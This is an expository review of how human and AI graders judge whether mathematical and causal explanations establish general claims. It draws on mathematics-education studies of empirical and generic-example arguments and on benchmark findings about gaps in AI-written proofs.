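# Human evaluation of AI-generated mathematical and causal explanations

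## What it takes to establish a general claim

AI systems write many kinds of explanations, including proofs of mathematical statements and accounts of why one thing causes another. In human evaluation, people read these explanations and judge whether they are sound. Teachers, examiners and journal referees have long judged other people's writing this way. Developers also use such judgements to compare and train AI systems, and anyone who wants to rely on an AI system's answer has to judge it for themselves.

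An explanation can be correct about every case it mentions and still give no good reason to believe the general claim its author draws from them, and this failure is easy to miss. Most of the evidence on whether graders notice it comes from related work, such as experiments with arguments written by people, expert marking of AI-written proofs, and studies of how people judge causes. All of this work builds on an older question from logic and mathematics education about what it takes for an argument to establish something about every member of a class.

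### Claims and verdicts

A *general claim* is a statement about every member of a class, such as all whole numbers or all patients of a certain kind. Each member is an *instance*. For example, the claim that any two odd numbers add up to an even number has infinitely many instances, including 7 + 9 and 213 + 399. A *counterexample* is an instance for which the claim is false, and one is enough to refute it. A mathematical "every" allows no exceptions, but everyday generalizations can. People still agree that birds fly after someone mentions emus. *Generics* (Restall, 2023) treats such sentences as rules of thumb that are useful despite their exceptions.

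A general causal claim, such as that a drug shortens an illness in every patient of some kind, needs a different kind of support than a mathematical claim does. The drug's effect doesn't follow from the definition of a patient, so the claim needs evidence of what happens with and without the drug, and reasons to expect the same in patients nobody has studied.

Researchers in mathematics education use the term *proof validation* for reading a purported proof to decide whether it establishes its claim. A claim can be true even when the argument for it fails to establish it. *Breaking the equation 'empirical argument = proof'* (Stylianides, 2009) describes a lesson where this happened. A high-attaining class of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds had to say how many 3-by-3 squares fit in a 60-by-60 grid. The pupils counted the squares in a 4-by-4 and a 5-by-5 grid, spotted the formula (n − 2)²,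 in some cases tried it on a 6-by-6 grid, and correctly answered 58² = 3364. All six pupils in the group that Stylianides watched wrote that they were sure, and all six gave the small grids as their reason.

The formula is right, but the pupils had no reason why it should still hold for a 60-by-60 grid. One available reason is that the top-left corner of a 3-by-3 square can be in any of the first n − 2 columns and any of the first n − 2 rows, so there are (n − 2)² positions whenever n is at least 3. A grader who passes the pupils' version because 3364 is the correct number makes a *false acceptance*, which means judging an unsound explanation to be sound. The opposite error, judging a sound explanation to be unsound, is a *false rejection*. Graders can easily make both errors with arguments that work through cases, because some of these arguments are complete proofs and others prove nothing.

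A grader can use a fairly mechanical test to check whether an argument establishes a general claim. In *Eliminating counterexamples*, Yopp, Ely and colleagues (2020) taught it to thirteen-year-olds, starting from the principle that a general claim is true if and only if no counterexample exists. The reader first describes what a counterexample would look like, then asks whether the argument makes one impossible. Their example is the claim that the product of two square numbers is a square. A counterexample would be a pair of squares whose product is not a square. Suppose an author rewrites 25 × 36 as 5² × 6² and regroups it as (5 × 6)² = 30². The reader then has to verify that the product of any two squares can be rewritten and regrouped in the same way. It can, so no counterexample exists. Yopp and colleagues add that a reader may also expect accepted methods of argument and some acknowledgement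 of the earlier results the author relies on.

### Patterns that fail late

In mathematics, an *empirical argument* supports a general claim by checking only some of its instances. It cannot rule out a counterexample among the unchecked instances, and the following formula shows how many instances can hold before a counterexample appears.

Put n = 0 into n² + n + 41 and the result is 41, a prime number (a number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself). For n = 1, 2 and 3 the results are 43, 47 and 53, again prime. This goes on up to n = 39, which gives the prime 1601. That makes forty checks without a failure. At n = 40 the formula gives

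40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41,

which is 41² and so not prime. Someone who tested 0, 7, 20 and 39 would have spread the cases out sensibly and learned nothing about 40. On the other hand, someone who asked *why* the values should be prime could have found a counterexample with almost no arithmetic, since at n = 41 all three terms are multiples of 41.

The class in Stylianides's account met a similar surprise in its next problem, which was to find the greatest number of regions formed inside a circle when every pair of spots on it is joined by a straight line. With 3, 4 and 5 spots the counts are 4, 8 and 16. The teacher asked about 15 spots, and the class was on its way to answering 2¹⁴ when one boy objected that the pattern already breaks at 6 spots. Doubling would give 32 regions there, but the maximum is 31.

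Each line adds one region, and each point where two lines cross inside the circle adds one more. Every pair of spots gives a line and every set of four spots gives at most one crossing, so the maximum number of regions is 1 plus the number of pairs plus the number of sets of four. This happens to agree with doubling for 3, 4 and 5 spots. For 15 spots it gives 1 + 105 + 1365 = 1471, whereas doubling would give 16,384.

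After this, the pupils wanted to test more, and more varied, cases, and one boy suggested 1, 75 and 100. When the teacher asked whether they could trust a pattern that had passed all those checks, one pupil answered, "You could spend your whole life and still miss one!" The teacher then showed them a statement about square numbers that holds for septillions of values before it fails.

What the pupils did at each stage has a name in the classification of pupils' proofs that Nicolas Balacheff published in 1988. *Naive empiricism* is trust in a few convenient cases: 7 + 9 = 16, 15 + 21 = 36 and 25 + 27 = 52, so two odd numbers always make an even one. In a *crucial experiment* the author picks cases that might break the claim, for example small odd numbers, large ones, two equal ones and two primes. Stylianides counts this as an advance, since the author is at least looking for a counterexample,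 but both are empirical arguments and neither is valid. (Readers do not always fall for them: most of the 38 undergraduates in *Students' beliefs about empirical arguments and mathematical proof* found such arguments unconvincing.)

Some arguments give a reason for every case they cover but still don't prove the general claim. For *How Access to Definitions Influences the Representations and Conceptual Insights*, a dissertation on future primary teachers, Nielsen (2023) interviewed a student, given the pseudonym Preston, who had to show that every terminating decimal is rational, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Preston used place value to justify the claim for decimals of one, two and three places, but got stuck on the infinitely many remaining places and finished with "etcetera, etcetera". He had no notation that covered all terminating decimals at once. Such notation gives a one-line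 proof, since a decimal that stops after k places is a whole number divided by 10ᵏ.

### A finite list that covers everything

Case checking does prove a general claim when the cases between them account for every instance. Take the claim that a square number leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. There are infinitely many squares, but division by 4 leaves only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3, so any whole number n has the form 4q + r, where r is one of those four. Squaring gives

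n² = (4q + r)² = 16q² + 8qr + r² = 4(4q² + 2qr) + r².

The first part is a multiple of 4 for every q, so n² leaves the same remainder as r² on division by 4. The four values of r² are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which leave remainders of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and this completes the proof. A grader who objects that the author "only tried four numbers" makes a false rejection.

Here a reader needs to check that the reduction from n to r is valid and that the list of values for r is complete. Nielsen makes the related point that any direct proof must be general both in how it represents the class and in the inferences it applies to that representation. Either can fail while the other is sound, and the calculations will look just as tidy.

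An argument by cases can fail because its list of cases is incomplete. For example, someone might claim that squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5, write n = 5q + r, correctly reduce n² to r², and then check only r = 0 and r = 1. Both results are right, but r = 2 gives remainder 4, which is a counterexample.

An invalid reduction is harder to spot. Suppose someone claims that 2ⁿ leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 exactly when n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. The author says that only the remainder of n matters and tries all three: 2⁰ = 1 leaves 1, 2¹ = 2 leaves 2, and 2² = 4 leaves 1. The list is complete and the arithmetic is correct, but the claim fails at n = 3. Since 3 leaves remainder 0, the reduction implies that 2³ leaves 1, like 2⁰, but 2³ = 8 leaves 2. Replacing n with its remainder on division by 3 is valid when finding the remainder of n², but not when n is an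 exponent. A reader who checked only the three calculations would miss the error, because it is in the assumption that only the remainder of n matters.

### Induction and "without loss of generality"

Induction looks quite different, but the same two checks apply. It proves a claim for all whole numbers from some starting point onwards. The author shows that the claim holds at the start, and that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. This second step is the reduction, since it turns the question about n + 1 into the question about n. The proof is complete if these steps, starting from the cases the author checked by hand, reach every instance.

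A well-known sham proof that all horses have the same colour fails in the inductive step. A single horse has one colour. Now suppose that any n horses always match, and take n + 1 of them in a row. Leave out the first horse and the other n match; leave out the last and the other n match. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all n + 1 match. This reasoning works for every n from 2 upwards, but when n = 1 there are only two horses, and neither belongs to both groups. This defeats the whole proof, because getting from one horse to any larger number requires the step from one to two.

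A proof can miss cases even when its inductive step is sound. Suppose someone claims that 4 and 5 pence stamps can make up every amount from 12 pence upwards, and argues that 12 = 4 + 4 + 4 and that adding a 4 pence stamp to any amount already made gives the amount 4 pence higher. Both points are correct, but together they cover only 12, 16, 20 and so on. The proof also needs 13 = 4 + 4 + 5, 14 = 4 + 5 + 5 and 15 = 5 + 5 + 5. From those four starting cases, adding 4 pence stamps gives every later amount.

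Mathematicians write "without loss of generality" when they prove one case and omit others that would go the same way. This is often valid. For example, to show that the larger of two numbers a and b equals half of a + b + |a − b|, where |a − b| is the distance between them, an author may assume that a is at least as large as b. Then |a − b| is a − b, and the formula gives half of 2a, which is a. The case where b is larger needs no separate proof, because swapping a and b changes neither side of the equation. These two cases cover every possibility, because one of the numbers must be at least as large as the other.

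The phrase "without loss of generality" can hide a gap when a claim involves three numbers. The product (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) stays the same if a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a. An author who notices this might write "without loss of generality a ≥ b ≥ c" and conclude that the product is never positive, since the first two factors are then at least 0 and the last is at most 0. But a = 3, b = 1, c = 2 gives 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2. The symmetry lets the author rotate the letters until a is the largest, but not also put b and c in order, so the argument omits half of the possible orderings. To check a use of the phrase, a reader needs to find which change of letters, or which other operation, turns each omitted case into the one on the page.

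### One example that stands for many

A *generic example* is a single worked instance whose steps use nothing special to it, so they carry over to every instance. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 can be added by pairing the ends, as 1 + 10, 2 + 9, 3 + 8, 4 + 7 and 5 + 6, which gives five pairs of 11 and a total of 55. Taken literally, this is a fact about one sum, but anyone who has followed it can add the numbers from 1 to 100 straight away, as fifty pairs of 101. Balacheff, whom Nielsen quotes, described the object in such an argument as "not there in its own right, but as a characteristic representative of the class".

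How general the pairing argument is depends on which features of 10 it uses. Each pair adds up to 11 because, going inwards, one number rises by 1 as the other falls by 1. This works for any last number n, with each pair adding up to n + 1. But the numbers pair off with nothing left over only because 10 is even. The argument therefore shows that the sum is n/2 pairs of n + 1, or n(n + 1)/2, only for even n. With 7 in place of 10, the pairs 1 + 7, 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 each add up to 8, and 4 has no partner. The total is 3 × 8 + 4 = 28, which matches n(n + 1)/2. The formula is true for all odd n too, but a proof by pairing has to deal with the middle number, and the example with 10 doesn't show how to do that.

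A different argument about the same sum is more general. If we write the numbers from 1 to 10 in a row and the numbers from 10 down to 1 underneath, each of the ten columns adds up to 11, so the two rows together make 110 and one row makes 55. This doesn't depend on 10 being even, so 10 represents all positive whole numbers here but only the even ones in the other argument. Whether 10 is a generic example therefore depends on how it is used. Leron and Zaslavsky (2013) make much the same point in *Generic Proving*, where they apply the test of genericity to the process of proving and not to the example itself.

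A simple example is the theorem that a perfect square has an odd number of factors. The number 36 can be factorised as 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12, 4 × 9 and 6 × 6. The first four factorisations each contribute two different factors and the last contributes one, so 36 has 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 factors. The argument uses only the fact that 36 is a square, so it applies to any perfect square. 36 is a better example than 169, which has just three factors and would show a learner too little of the structure.

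Leron and Zaslavsky also give the clearest illustration of how a generic example can mislead. Their example is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 7, a rearrangement that sends each number to exactly one place and never sends two numbers to the same place. It sends 1 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 back to 1, which closes a loop. The number 4 stays where it is, and 5 and 7 change places. The theorem is that every permutation splits into separate loops, as this one does. A reader can see the loops close in the example without learning why they must. The number 2 could not have gone to 6 instead, leaving 1 as a tail hanging off the loop, because 1 already goes to 6 and two numbers may not go to the same place. This is the key step of the proof, and a reader could follow the whole example without encountering it. A step that an author asserts or skips although the conclusion depends on it is called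 a *logical gap*. The gap is hard to see in a generic example because the reader watches the thing that needs proof "just happen", as Leron and Zaslavsky put it.

### When a generic argument counts as a proof

Leron and Zaslavsky conclude that a generic proof has considerable force and yet "does not really prove the theorem". Nielsen, who reviews some forty years of this dispute, cites Tim Rowland's more generous view that a generic example can sometimes be fully sufficient to convince and explain. She traces the disagreement to different views of who is responsible for the generality. A bare worked example falls short if the author has to communicate the generality, but it may pass if a reader only has to be able to perceive it.

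In *When does an argument use a generic example?*, Ely and Yopp (2016) judge the argument itself. Their test, as Nielsen reports it, is that each step must rely on a general property of the example. They object that earlier accounts let the verdict depend on what the reader assumes, which can misrepresent what the argument's author was thinking. In *Generic Example Proving Criteria for All*, Yopp, Ely and Johnson-Leung (2015) had already separated this test from advice on choosing good examples for teaching. The separation is useful to a grader because an argument about 169 may be poor teaching but still be as general as the one about 36, provided it relies only on the fact that 169 is a square.

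In *When Is a Generic Argument a Proof?*, Reid and Vallejo Vargas (2018) argue that a generic argument is a proof only if it sets off a convincing deductive train of thought in the reader's mind and respects the conventions of the community in which it appears. One reader of the two rows of numbers from 1 to 10 may see that the columns would match for any last number. Another may think that 10 is a reasonably large number and that the formula has survived a test, and so treat the same lines as a crucial experiment. On this view, only the first reader has a proof. Ely and Yopp want a verdict that does not depend on the reader.

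The two positions are closer in practice, because Reid and Vallejo Vargas also want teachers to look for two things in written work. One is evidence that the pupil is aware of generality, such as a remark that the same reasoning applies to the other cases. The other is mathematical evidence of reasoning, meaning the reasons why the structure of the example recurs elsewhere. The second requirement resembles Ely and Yopp's test. The first is an addition, meant to show the teacher whether the pupil saw the general pattern or merely calculated. There is a smaller disagreement about form. Leander Kempen and Rolf Biehler, in work that Nielsen summarises, hold that a narrative in words is what makes a generic argument valid, whereas Reid and Vallejo Vargas accept arrows and labels that serve the same purpose.

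Both requirements are hard to meet. *The opaque nature of generic examples* (2020) analyses 27 arguments by student teachers who were told to prove a statement about multiplication with a generic example, and finds no complete generic example among them. Another study in Nielsen's review, by Dogan and Williams-Pierce, sorted teachers' attempts and found that some were empirical arguments phrased in general-sounding language, while others showed awareness of generality but lacked sufficient reasons.

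A child's wording can reveal something about their thinking, but only indirectly. Knox and Kontorovich (2022), in *Are Learners Referring to the General or the Particular?*, recorded 28 eight- and nine-year-olds in New Zealand as they argued about sums of odd and even numbers with dotted tiles. Some children counted the total and reported that it was even. Others referred to the structure. One girl held up tiles for 6 and 3 and said, "Whatever odd number it is we'll still have one more sticking out." Knox and Kontorovich list verbal signs that a child is using an example generically, such as the future tense, indefinite articles ("an odd", "an even") and phrases like "for example". But one girl, Sadie, pointed to the single dot left "hanging off" when she joined two tiles, and still tried one pair after another to see what would happen. She described the structure of each result without explaining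 why it had to come out that way.

These criteria come from classrooms, where the reader wants to find out what a pupil understands and can usually ask. They transfer unevenly to AI-generated text. A language model can easily write a sentence that claims generality, so such a sentence is weak evidence that the text contains the general reason. The claim may even be false. Adding "the same reasoning works for any whole number" to the five pairs of 11 would meet the requirement of awareness with a false statement about how far the argument extends. The requirement of a reason at each step transfers better, because a grader can test it without knowing anything about the author. If the grader replaces 10 with 7 and repeats the steps, the 4 is left without a partner.

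## How AI-written proofs fail to be general

An AI-written proof can fail to cover every instance for several reasons, even though its conclusion is often true. Inequality problems are a good example, and *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of them called IneqMath. The task is either to find the largest or smallest constant C that keeps an inequality true for all permitted values of its variables, or to choose the sign, such as ≤ or ≥, that belongs between two expressions. Either answer is a general claim with infinitely many instances, and a language model can guess it correctly without an argument that covers them.

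### Conclusions from sample values

One IneqMath problem asks how these two expressions compare for all positive a, b and c:

(a + √(ab) + ∛(abc)) / 3  and  ∛(a × (a + b)/2 × (a + b + c)/3)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried a = b = c = 1, where both expressions equal 1, and a = 1, b = 4, c = 16, where the first is about 2.33 and the second about 2.60. After more tests, it answered that the first expression never exceeds the second. This is correct, but the model supported it only with test cases. Drawing a general conclusion from test cases without further justification is a *toy-case error*.

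A solver can legitimately try out values to explore a problem, to show that an expression reaches a bound, or to refute a claim. But a refutation is only valid if the arithmetic is correct. On another problem, GPT-4o mini rejected a true inequality because an arithmetic error in one test case made the left side come out smaller than the right.

A toy-case error can also involve infinitely many instances. One problem asks for the largest C such that

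(a² + 1)(b² + 1)(c² + 1) ≥ (ab + bc + ca − abc)² + C × abc

for all non-negative a, b and c. One response set a = b = c = t, used calculus to show that C = 4 is the best constant under that restriction, and gave 4 as its answer. The calculus is sound and covers every positive t, but it doesn't cover a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 or any other triple with unequal values.

### Cases and inductions left unfinished

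*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026) tested five models on graph theory, where a graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Eleven of the 63 problems ask for graduate-level proofs. Three people who teach and grade graduate mathematics compared each proof with a reference solution, without knowing which model had written the proof. An AI judge, GPT-4o, also marked the proofs. Each marker gave every failed proof one label, such as "incomplete reasoning" for a correct argument that stops before reaching its conclusion.

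This was the most common label on a problem about odd cycles. An odd cycle is a closed route that visits no point twice and has an odd number of lines. The models had to construct four odd cycles in a graph that stays connected no matter which two points you remove. They tended to start with the right theorem, the Fan Lemma, but then fail to construct all four cycles.

A complete proof starts from one odd cycle and a point off it. The Fan Lemma gives three separate routes from the point to the cycle, forming a wheel with three spokes and three inner loops, each made of two spokes and a stretch of the rim. Adding up the lengths of the inner loops counts the odd rim once and every spoke twice, so the total is odd, and either all three loops are odd or exactly one is. If all three are odd, they and the rim make four odd cycles. If only one is odd, it and the rim make two, and merging the odd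 loop with each of the even ones in turn, leaving out the spoke they share, gives the other two. A proof that covers only the first case does not establish the result for graphs in the second.

The human markers passed, on average, 81% of the proofs by GPT-5 but only 21% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 12% by Mistral Large 3, 9% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none by Llama 3.3. Nader and colleagues suggest that models often reach the key intermediate step and then fail to complete the final case analysis or induction. They infer this from differences between the markers' labels, not from a count of unfinished proofs. On one problem, the human markers reported both faulty execution and incompleteness while the AI judge reported only faulty execution, but on another it was the AI judge that mainly reported incompleteness. Across the eleven problems, the most common label was a correct method with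 an error in applying it.

Something similar happens in research mathematics when an author proves a claim piece by piece without checking that the pieces fit together. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research to AI systems. One question concerns smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports that the AI-written answer correctly showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, but did not check that these local changes are compatible where they overlap.

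In a formal proof, which a computer program checks step by step, an unfinished part is easy to see because it remains as an open goal or the placeholder "sorry". In ordinary prose, an author can hide the same gap by writing "the remaining cases are similar". *MA-ProofBench* (2026) counted 80 incomplete formal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro on its harder problems, where this was the model's most common kind of failure.

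### False lemmas

A lemma is a smaller result used to prove the main one. If the lemma is false, a proof that relies on it does not establish the main result, even if every later step follows correctly.

An IneqMath problem asks for the largest possible value of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab, where a, b, c, d and e are positive numbers that add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out that the expression stays the same if you replace each letter with the next one (and e with a), and claimed that any maximum must therefore have all five numbers equal. This gives the right answer, 5, but symmetry doesn't force a maximum to occur at equal values. For example, a² + b² is also symmetric, but if a and b are non-negative and add up to 2, its smallest value is 2, at a = b = 1, while a = 2 and b = 0 gives 4.

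Models also present false lemmas as established theorems. On a GTBench problem about even cycles, two of the human markers found that four of the five models had invented or misstated a theorem about bipartite subgraphs (parts of a graph whose points split into two groups, with lines only between the groups). The AI judge also marked these answers as failures, but for using the wrong method.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the First Proof questions, and found that the conclusion of every proof depended on an unsupported claim. In one proof, the model states that two probability distributions are equivalent and calls this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the case the question is about, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it. The audit can't show how common such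 errors are, because it covered only eight proofs on questions already known for them, but it does show how hard they are to find. A search for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by an AI check, caught the problem in only four of the eight proofs. In most of the others, the model had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions don't hold.

### Extra assumptions

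An argument may also prove its claim only for instances that meet an extra condition, which the author either never mentions or presents as harmless. One IneqMath problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for all x, y and z from 0 to 1. A response assumed "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1. The expression then becomes −x(x − 1)², which ranges from −4/27 to 0, but the response nevertheless gave C = 4/27.

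The response's answer of 4/27 happens to be correct. The expression equals 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 when x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1, and no permitted values make it larger. But the response assumes y = z = 1, which excludes this case, and relabelling the variables doesn't turn it into one the response covers.

Sometimes the extra assumption changes the problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. In the 21 responses they had returned, the mathematicians judged the output a complete solution in five cases and a correct solution to an easier version of the problem in two. A reader who checks such a proof line by line will find no errors, so they also have to compare what it proves with the original question.

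### Decimals in place of a derivation

OpenAI's o3-mini had to compare

a²/(a + 2b³) + b²/(b + 2c³) + c²/(c + 2a³)

with 1, for positive a, b and c that add up to 3. It found that the sum is exactly 1 when all three are equal and about 2.774 when they are 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and concluded that the sum is always at least 1. This is a toy-case error too, but the rounding adds a risk of its own, because close to 1 a rounded total can land on the wrong side.

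Decimals can also hide a mistake. In another problem x, y and z are positive, xy + yz + zx is at least 3, and the task is to find the largest C such that

x/√(4x + 5y) + y/√(4y + 5z) + z/√(4z + 5x) ≥ C.

One response gave the constant as 3 divided by the sixth root of 779 and reported this as 1.0845. But x = y = z = 1 makes the left side 1, so no constant above 1 can be right. The decimal is also wrong. Since 3⁶ = 729, the sixth root of 779 is slightly more than 3, and the quotient is slightly less than 1.

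### How common the errors were in IneqMath

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models on 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad-level medallists. The prompt asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". One AI judge checked the final answer, and four others each looked for a different kind of error in the steps: toy-case errors, logical gaps, improper approximations and miscalculations. A solution counted as correct overall only if it passed all five checks.

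Across the 24 models in the main results, an average of 43.0% of solutions had the right answer and 5.0% passed all five judges. Logical gaps occurred in 85.0% of solutions, toy-case errors in 59.7%, and improper approximations in 26.9%. Only 6.8% contained miscalculations, so a reader who checked just the arithmetic would have missed most of the errors.

The models differed a great deal, as these percentages from Sheng and colleagues show:

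| Model | Correct answer | No toy-case error | No logical gap | No improper approximation | Passed all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.0 | 93.5 | 39.5 | 91.5 | 21.0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 53.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 17.5 | 81.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 59.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.0 | 49.0 | 4.0 | 93.5 | 2.0 |

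Grok 3 mini gave the most correct answers of these six models, but its score fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when the steps were graded too. OpenAI's o3 almost never argued from sample values, but most of its solutions had a logical gap. So avoiding sample values isn't enough to make a proof general, since a model can write every line in terms of a, b and c and still skip a necessary step.

The limit on answer length and the form of the problems both affect these figures. Most of the reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, were limited to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This may have cut some of o3's answers short, since its overall score rose from 21.0% to about 31% with a higher limit. The limit probably affected other models in the averages more, and an unfinished answer has fewer steps to fault. But the limit doesn't explain every low score, since o1 stayed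 at 8.0% when its limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens. The problems also ask for a constant or a sign, which a model can guess from examples. The same models might have argued from samples less often if asked to prove a stated inequality.

### How reliable the AI judges were

Language models produced all of these counts. o4-mini, which was also one of the models under test, judged solutions for both toy cases and logical gaps. Sheng and colleagues checked the judges against human labels on 80 solutions. A single judge that assessed the answer and all four kinds of error at once agreed poorly with the human labels, while the five separate judges agreed much better.

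The toy-case judge agreed with the human label on 91% of the solutions, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.97. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of positive human labels that the judge matches. The judge answers "True" when it considers the reasoning valid. If "True" is the positive verdict, about one in seven of the solutions it passed contained a toy-case error, while it rarely faulted a sound one, so the reported error rate is probably too low. If finding an error is the positive verdict, the reported rate is probably too high. The first reading fits the four judge errors that the paper prints, which are all false acceptances. They include the solutions above that set a = b = c = t, assumed y = z = 1 and reported 1.0845.

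The agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. Sheng and colleagues used the same 80 solutions to measure agreement and to choose the language model for each judge. The solutions also came from a development set that included the problems experts had considered too easy for the main test.

Human verdicts can be wrong too, as one example in the paper shows. The problem is to find the largest C such that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ C when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle with perimeter 3. With a theorem as a hint, o4-mini correctly derived that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1. It then invalidly concluded from these bounds that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3 = 13/3. The paper marks this response as correct, and the expert comment praises its rigour.

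The proof reaches the right constant through invalid reasoning. An upper bound of 1 on abc can't help show that a sum containing it is large. The same reasoning would prove that a² + b² + c² + 4abc is at least 3 + 4 = 7, but the sum is about 5.5 when a = b = 1.4 and c = 0.2. People who were looking for exactly this kind of flaw wrongly accepted the proof, and the correct final answer may have made the flaw easier to miss.

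### Results from newer models

The models tested in IneqMath date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them, so its percentages don't describe current systems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and 40.0%.

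The kinds of error also differed. In 41 of its 94 failed proofs, GPT-5.5 misread the problem or pursued the wrong goal. Another 26 had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims, and 12 relied on unsupported premises or misapplied theorems. Only two had structural errors, a category that includes incomplete arguments. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had 18 structural errors among its 177 failures.

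None of these categories matches the toy-case error, so the figures can't show whether it has become rarer. Researchers also define error categories differently. For example, *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) counts a missing edge case as a logical error but an unsupported extra assumption as a hallucination, although either can leave part of a general claim unproved.

An AI system scored these proofs too. Kong and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. On 94 proofs that it had not seen in training, the system accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. Some of the invalid proofs it accepted may have been incomplete arguments. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 acted as a checker and accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of which had structural errors. If the scoring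 system has a similar weakness, GPT-5.5's own proofs contained more than two structural errors.

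## Whether readers accept examples as proof

GPT-4.1 compared two expressions by trying a few values of a, b and c, and its answer was correct. A human grader who reads the response might become fairly sure the answer is right but still say the response doesn't prove it. The same grader might also try a few values in an exam if they were short of time and had no better idea.

A reader's *conviction*, meaning how sure they are that a claim is true, is separate from whether they call the argument for it a proof and from whether they would write such an argument themselves. Researchers have often measured one of these things and drawn conclusions about another. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) describes an influential 1998 definition by Harel and Sowder, under which a proof is whatever argument a person uses to remove their own doubts or to persuade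 others. Researchers who use this definition can easily assume that pupils who write lists of examples find them convincing.

### Pupils and trainee teachers

In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee primary teachers to judge arguments for a mathematical statement. Some arguments were empirical, meaning that they relied on examples, and others were deductive, meaning that each step was supposed to follow from earlier ones. Martin and Harel call the empirical arguments "inductive", but they are unrelated to proof by induction. More than half of the trainees accepted an empirical argument as a valid mathematical proof, whether or not the statement was familiar.

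Many of the trainees also accepted an incorrect deductive argument, 38% when the statement was familiar and 52% when it was unfamiliar. A little over 60% accepted a correct one. A special trust in examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, because many of these readers had trouble telling sound arguments from unsound ones in general. Over a third accepted both an empirical argument and a correct deductive one.

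For *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) surveyed nearly 2,500 high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in the United Kingdom. Given the same arguments, pupils often chose algebraic ones as likely to get the best mark but avoided algebra when choosing the one they would adopt themselves. For themselves, they preferred arguments that they could evaluate and that they found convincing and explanatory. In their own proofs they mostly relied on examples, although most knew the limitations of this approach. The most successful pupils wrote their proofs in everyday language.

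Other researchers have also counted how often people argue from examples when they have to write a proof. Weber and colleagues bring together the results of Healy and Hoyles with those of Knuth, Choppin and Bieda, of Recio and Godino, and of Iannone and Inglis:

| Who wrote the arguments | Study | Empirical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 middle-school pupils | Knuth, Choppin and Bieda | 36% to 81%, depending on the task |
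| Nearly 2,500 pupils aged 14 and 15 | Healy and Hoyles | 34% for a familiar claim, 43% for an unfamiliar one |
| Over 400 first-year university students | Recio and Godino | about 40% |
| 76 mathematics undergraduates | Iannone and Inglis | 2 of 221 attempts |

Weber and colleagues object that figures like these don't show what the writers were trying to do. A pupil may want to be certain, or may only want some credit for an unfinished answer. Knuth, Choppin and Bieda noticed that their pupils used examples more often for complicated statements, and suspected that the pupils found a deductive argument too hard. A person can know that a proof would be better but decide that looking for one would take too long and probably fail.

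### Students who have studied proof

In 2010, Keith Weber tried to separate belief from acceptance by asking 28 mathematics undergraduates whether they found an empirical argument convincing and whether it was a proof. All had completed an introductory course on proof. Only one student found the argument fully convincing, and two called it an acceptable proof. In explaining their judgements, 26 cited the limitations of reasoning from examples.

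This is hard to reconcile with the idea that students typically know that examples aren't proof but find them convincing anyway. Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in *Mathematics majors' perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs*, cite several studies for this idea, including Segal (2000) and Brown (2014). Weber's interviews don't rule it out, because a student who was 95% sure of the claim after reading the examples could honestly have said that they weren't "fully convincing".

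Researchers also disagree about why advanced students reject empirical arguments. Weber's interviews suggest that students understand the limitations of such arguments, whereas Zhen and colleagues cite Segal and Brown for the possibility that students are following class conventions or their teachers' instructions. The difference matters when an argument by cases is valid, because a student who has only learned the rule "examples don't prove anything" might reject it, while one who understands the reason for the rule would check whether the cases are complete.

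For *Students' beliefs about empirical arguments and mathematical proof*, Miller, Case and Davies (2022) surveyed 38 undergraduates at the start and end of an introductory proof course. The students read four arguments for each of four claims, one of which was that the sum of two even numbers is even. They classified each argument as logically flawed, correct but not rigorous, true only for some cases, or strong.

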